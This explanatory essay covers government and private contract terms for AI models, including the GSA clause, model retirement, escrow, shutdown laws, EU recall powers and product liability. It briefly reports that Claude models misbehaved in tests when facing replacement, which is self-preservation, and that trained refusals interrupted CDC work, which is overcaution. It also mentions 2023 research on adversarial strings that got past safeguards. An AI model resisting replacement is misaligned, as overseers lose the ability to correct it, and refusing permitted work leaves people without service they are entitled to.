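The US government has far more bargaining power than a hospital. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing for much of the government, published a draft contract clause for AI in March 2026, shortly after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic over the "all lawful uses" term. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* presents that dispute as part of the clause's background.

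GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system for "any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's own discretionary policies. A vendor that cut off an agency over how it used the model would therefore have broken the contract, although the draft would not have removed the vendor's technical ability to do so.

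The draft also said that the ban on refusals did not require the vendor to retrain the model or change its weights. A vendor would have had to remove filters and account rules that enforced its own policies, but it could apparently have kept refusals that came from training. Those refusals would have continued to interrupt government work, as they did at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

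GSA softened the clause after companies objected. The June version limited the government to using the model for the purposes and scope of work in the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also dropped the ban on policy-based refusals, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause*.

GSA adopted a final version in late September, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a class deviation, a change to the agency's purchasing rules that applies ahead of formal rulemaking. Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that the clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and processes government data, but not AI that a contractor uses only internally. The clause overrides conflicting terms of service, including ones that users accept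 with a click.

The government kept the right to "suspend use of the LLM at any time" (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems. If the government ends an order because the contractor is at fault, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the system is capped at 25 per cent of the order's value, or $500,000 on a $2 million order.

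Vendors accepted less strict duties. Before a contractor replaces or discontinues a model, it must make "reasonable efforts" to let the agency use the old and new versions side by side, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. If a change makes the model materially less truthful or weakens its safeguards, the contractor must report it within seven days of identifying it, so the report may arrive after the change. Agencies may run their own automated tests on the system as their staff use it.

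Zava recommends that private buyers copy this structure, but notes that it is weaker for the many who buy through a reseller. When another company controls the model's retirement, as it does in those cases, the contractor only has to pass on the news within five business days and make its best efforts to provide the successor. These buyers should ask to see the reseller's contract with the developer, because a reseller that is owed 60 days' notice, for example, can't reliably promise its customers 180.

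The clause also requires the contractor to permanently delete government data and any fine-tuned weights at the end of the contract, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. An agency that wants to reuse an adapter with the next supplier has to ask for it before the contract ends.

Published accounts of the adopted federal government-wide clause do not mention a general ban on vendors cutting off service. The Pentagon went further on lawful use in January 2026, when Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. But that wording covers only which uses a vendor may object to, so a department worried about losing the service still needs separate terms on suspension, and preferably a copy of the system that the vendor cannot access.

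### When support ends

Advance notice gives customers time to move off a model that is being retired, but some will want to keep it. A vendor can let them do so in several ways, and which one works depends on how the service ends.

The weakest commitment is to preserve a model's weights. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to do this because some users value particular models, researchers may want to study old ones, and Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. It also mentioned the possibility that models have welfare of their own. Preserving the weights makes it possible to bring a model back later but doesn't guarantee it. Anthropic's promise also lasts only as long as the company does, so it would end when a customer might need it most. In a bankruptcy, the weights would be an asset for creditors to sell.

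In an escrow arrangement, a neutral third party holds a copy of the software and releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the vendor abandoning the product. Businesses have long done this with source code. For an AI model, the deposit must include the weights, the program that runs them, the filters, the system prompt and setup instructions. The customer should pay someone to start the model from the deposit once a year, because a missing file can make the rest useless.

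A bankrupt vendor may stop paying the escrow agent, and American bankruptcy law often blocks contract terms that take effect merely because a company has filed for bankruptcy. It is safer to tie release from escrow to something the customer can observe, such as the service being down for ten days. If the person managing the bankrupt vendor rejects a licence of intellectual property, section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code lets the customer keep its existing rights, including those under a related escrow agreement, as long as it continues to pay. But the customer cannot make the vendor run servers or supply updates. A customer with only API access may have no such licence, so the contract has to grant one that takes effect on release.

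Escrow is a bad way to preserve a dangerous model, because every deposit adds a copy that could be stolen and that the vendor would have to retrieve in a recall. A release to 50 customers would create 50 copies outside the vendor's safeguards. The escrow agreement can instead name an approved host to receive the weights, run them with the original filters and serve all 50 customers. The agreement should also suspend any release if the vendor withdrew the model for safety reasons. If the customer is foreign, an export order could forbid the escrow agent to hand over the weights.

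The vendor could also publish the weights when it retires the model. Elon Musk's xAI did this in August 2025 with Grok 2.5, which it had already replaced. Publication protects customers against the vendor's later bankruptcy better than any other measure, because nobody has to keep a promise afterwards. It also suits small or old models whose abilities are already common. However, it can't be reversed, and an old model can still be harmful. In 2023 a team led by Andy Zou used open models to find strings of text that got past safeguards, and many also worked on closed models. Publishing a retired model that is closely related to the vendor's current ones could help attackers get past the current models' safeguards.

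A vendor that is about to fail has little time to arrange for its products to keep working. Embodied did so for its Moxie robots with a final update that let them connect to OpenMoxie, software that owners run at home. Without that update, the robots would have kept trying to connect to servers that no longer existed. OpenMoxie still relied on an outside company's language model for conversation, so owners depended on that company instead of Embodied, though with a better chance of changing supplier later. A buyer of connected devices can ask at the time of purchase for such an update to be held by an escrow agent, so that its release does not depend on a few employees working through the company's final weeks.

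A long notice period and an approved host would probably serve the hospital best. But if the vendor retired the triage model because it misjudged patients, the hospital should not want to use any of these measures to bring it back.

### Duties to keep control

While these terms limit a vendor's control, other rules require it to keep some. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties begin in December 2027, makers of connected products must provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years, and tell buyers when it ends. A maker needs some channel to the product to deliver updates, so it may not be able to lawfully sell a version without one, even if the buyer asks.

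California came close to requiring an off switch for AI models. In August 2024, its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as stopping the model's training, every copy "controlled by a developer", and every modified version that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether it would disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies that rented out large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to stop their customers' models.

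Wiener added the words about control in response to open-source developers, who had objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's machines. Excluding those copies made the duty possible to fulfil, but it also made the word "full" misleading. For the vendor with 1,000 installations, 900 of them hosted, a legally full shutdown would probably have stopped those 900 and left the other 100 running. A developer that published its weights would have had even less to shut down, since the copies other people downloaded would not count.

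SB 1047 would have partly addressed this by also requiring developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models, or modified versions of them, from causing critical harm, and to weigh that risk before releasing the weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. His main objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost and ignored how people would use them, even though smaller models might be just as dangerous. SB 53, the narrower law that California passed in 2025, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents but does not require a shutdown capability.

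### Stopping, withdrawal and recall in the EU

The EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt. These people are usually the customer's staff. The Act does not require the vendor to have a remote kill switch.

A vendor that has reason to think one of its high-risk systems breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and inform its customers. The Act defines a recall as any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return, removal from service or disabling. A vendor is therefore carrying out a recall when it phones a hospital with an offline server and asks it to stop the model. National authorities can order corrective action, withdrawal or recall, and can restrict a system themselves if the vendor does not act.

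The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July, postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, which include triage of emergency patients, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The delay leaves a gap, but EU medical-device law partly fills it for the hospital because it already requires manufacturers to correct or recall dangerous devices.

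General-purpose models have separate rules. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk and can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before making such a demand, the Commission may open a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments instead.

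The Commission can also use these powers on open-weight models, but fining the developer would not stop people from running copies they had already downloaded. The recall power is therefore most effective against vendors that chose to keep control of their models.

### Proposals in the United States

American lawmakers have proposed controlling the release of AI systems more often than controlling copies already in use. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deploying them. Developers who deployed without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The requirement would work equally well for open and closed models, because it would apply before anyone had a copy.

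Anthropic wants a statute for blocking unsafe deployments. It would replace private letters like the one that stopped Fable 5, but it could also make such orders more frequent by removing doubts about their legality. Customers would gain most if the statute required published reasons, a quick hearing and an exemption for uses where a sudden stop would endanger people. UCITA contained versions of the hearing and the exemption 25 years ago.

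New York's attorney general created a unit in November 2026 to enforce the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, as Crowell & Moring noted. Like SB 53, that law deals mainly with safety plans and incident reports. Federal bills that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 and will have to be reintroduced.

### Liability that follows control

A vendor's control over an AI system can also make the vendor liable for harm. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over a network. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

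Under the 1985 directive, a manufacturer could usually escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it put the product on the market. The new directive removes this defence where the defect comes from something still within the manufacturer's control, such as an update, a connected service or the lack of an update needed for safety. Control includes being able to supply updates, even if the manufacturer never does, so a vendor that fails to supply a needed safety update cannot escape liability by arguing that the product was safe when sold.

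| Cause of the harm | Vendor that can still update the model | Vendor that gave up control at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Defect present at delivery | Liable | Liable |
| Defect from the vendor's later update | Liable | Does not arise |
| No update against a danger that appeared later | Liable | Usually not liable |
| Major change by someone else, without the vendor's consent | Usually the person who made it | Usually the person who made it |

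The third row suggests that the directive rewards vendors for giving up control. So does a further defence, which most member states are likely to keep, for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. For a vendor that keeps control, this includes knowledge gained up to the moment that control ends. Suppose a vendor delivers a model in March 2027, researchers publish a new way to make it give dangerous medical advice in June 2028, and a patient is harmed that September. If the vendor hosts the model, it had three months to respond to a known defect. If it handed over the weights in 2027 and cannot update them, it can argue that the defect was undiscoverable while it controlled the model.

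The reward is probably small for most vendors. Selling access to a hosted model earns money every month, and a company would be unlikely to give that up to avoid occasional claims. A vendor that gives up control also remains liable for defects present at delivery, but can no longer fix them before they hurt someone. An injured person might argue that a powerful model was defective from the start because its developer released it with no way to correct it. No court has yet ruled on that argument.

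Developers of open-weight models have more to gain, because the directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model would normally qualify, while a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its cloud service might not. Courts may also have to decide whether a file of weights is software, which the directive covers, or information, which it does not. If the developer is exempt, the liability falls on the company that builds the model into a product. For a triage tool, that would be the supplier that sold it to the hospital, which at least chose the model and could test it.

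The directive does little for customers who lose a service. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property not used solely for work, or loss of data never used for work. A patient hurt because a triage tool stopped working could have a case. The hospital could not use the directive to recover the cost of the interruption, and Revlon could not have used it to recover the cost of its three lost days, so businesses still need a contract.

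Lawmakers could reduce the reward for giving up control by judging vendors on the control they could reasonably have kept. Giving up all control over a model that could help someone make a pathogen might then count as a defect in itself. But applying the same test to every product would give vendors of thermostats and tractors a legal excuse to keep switches that owners have good reason to refuse. The test would have to depend on how much harm the product could do after leaving the vendor's hands. A thermostat vendor could usually give up control safely.
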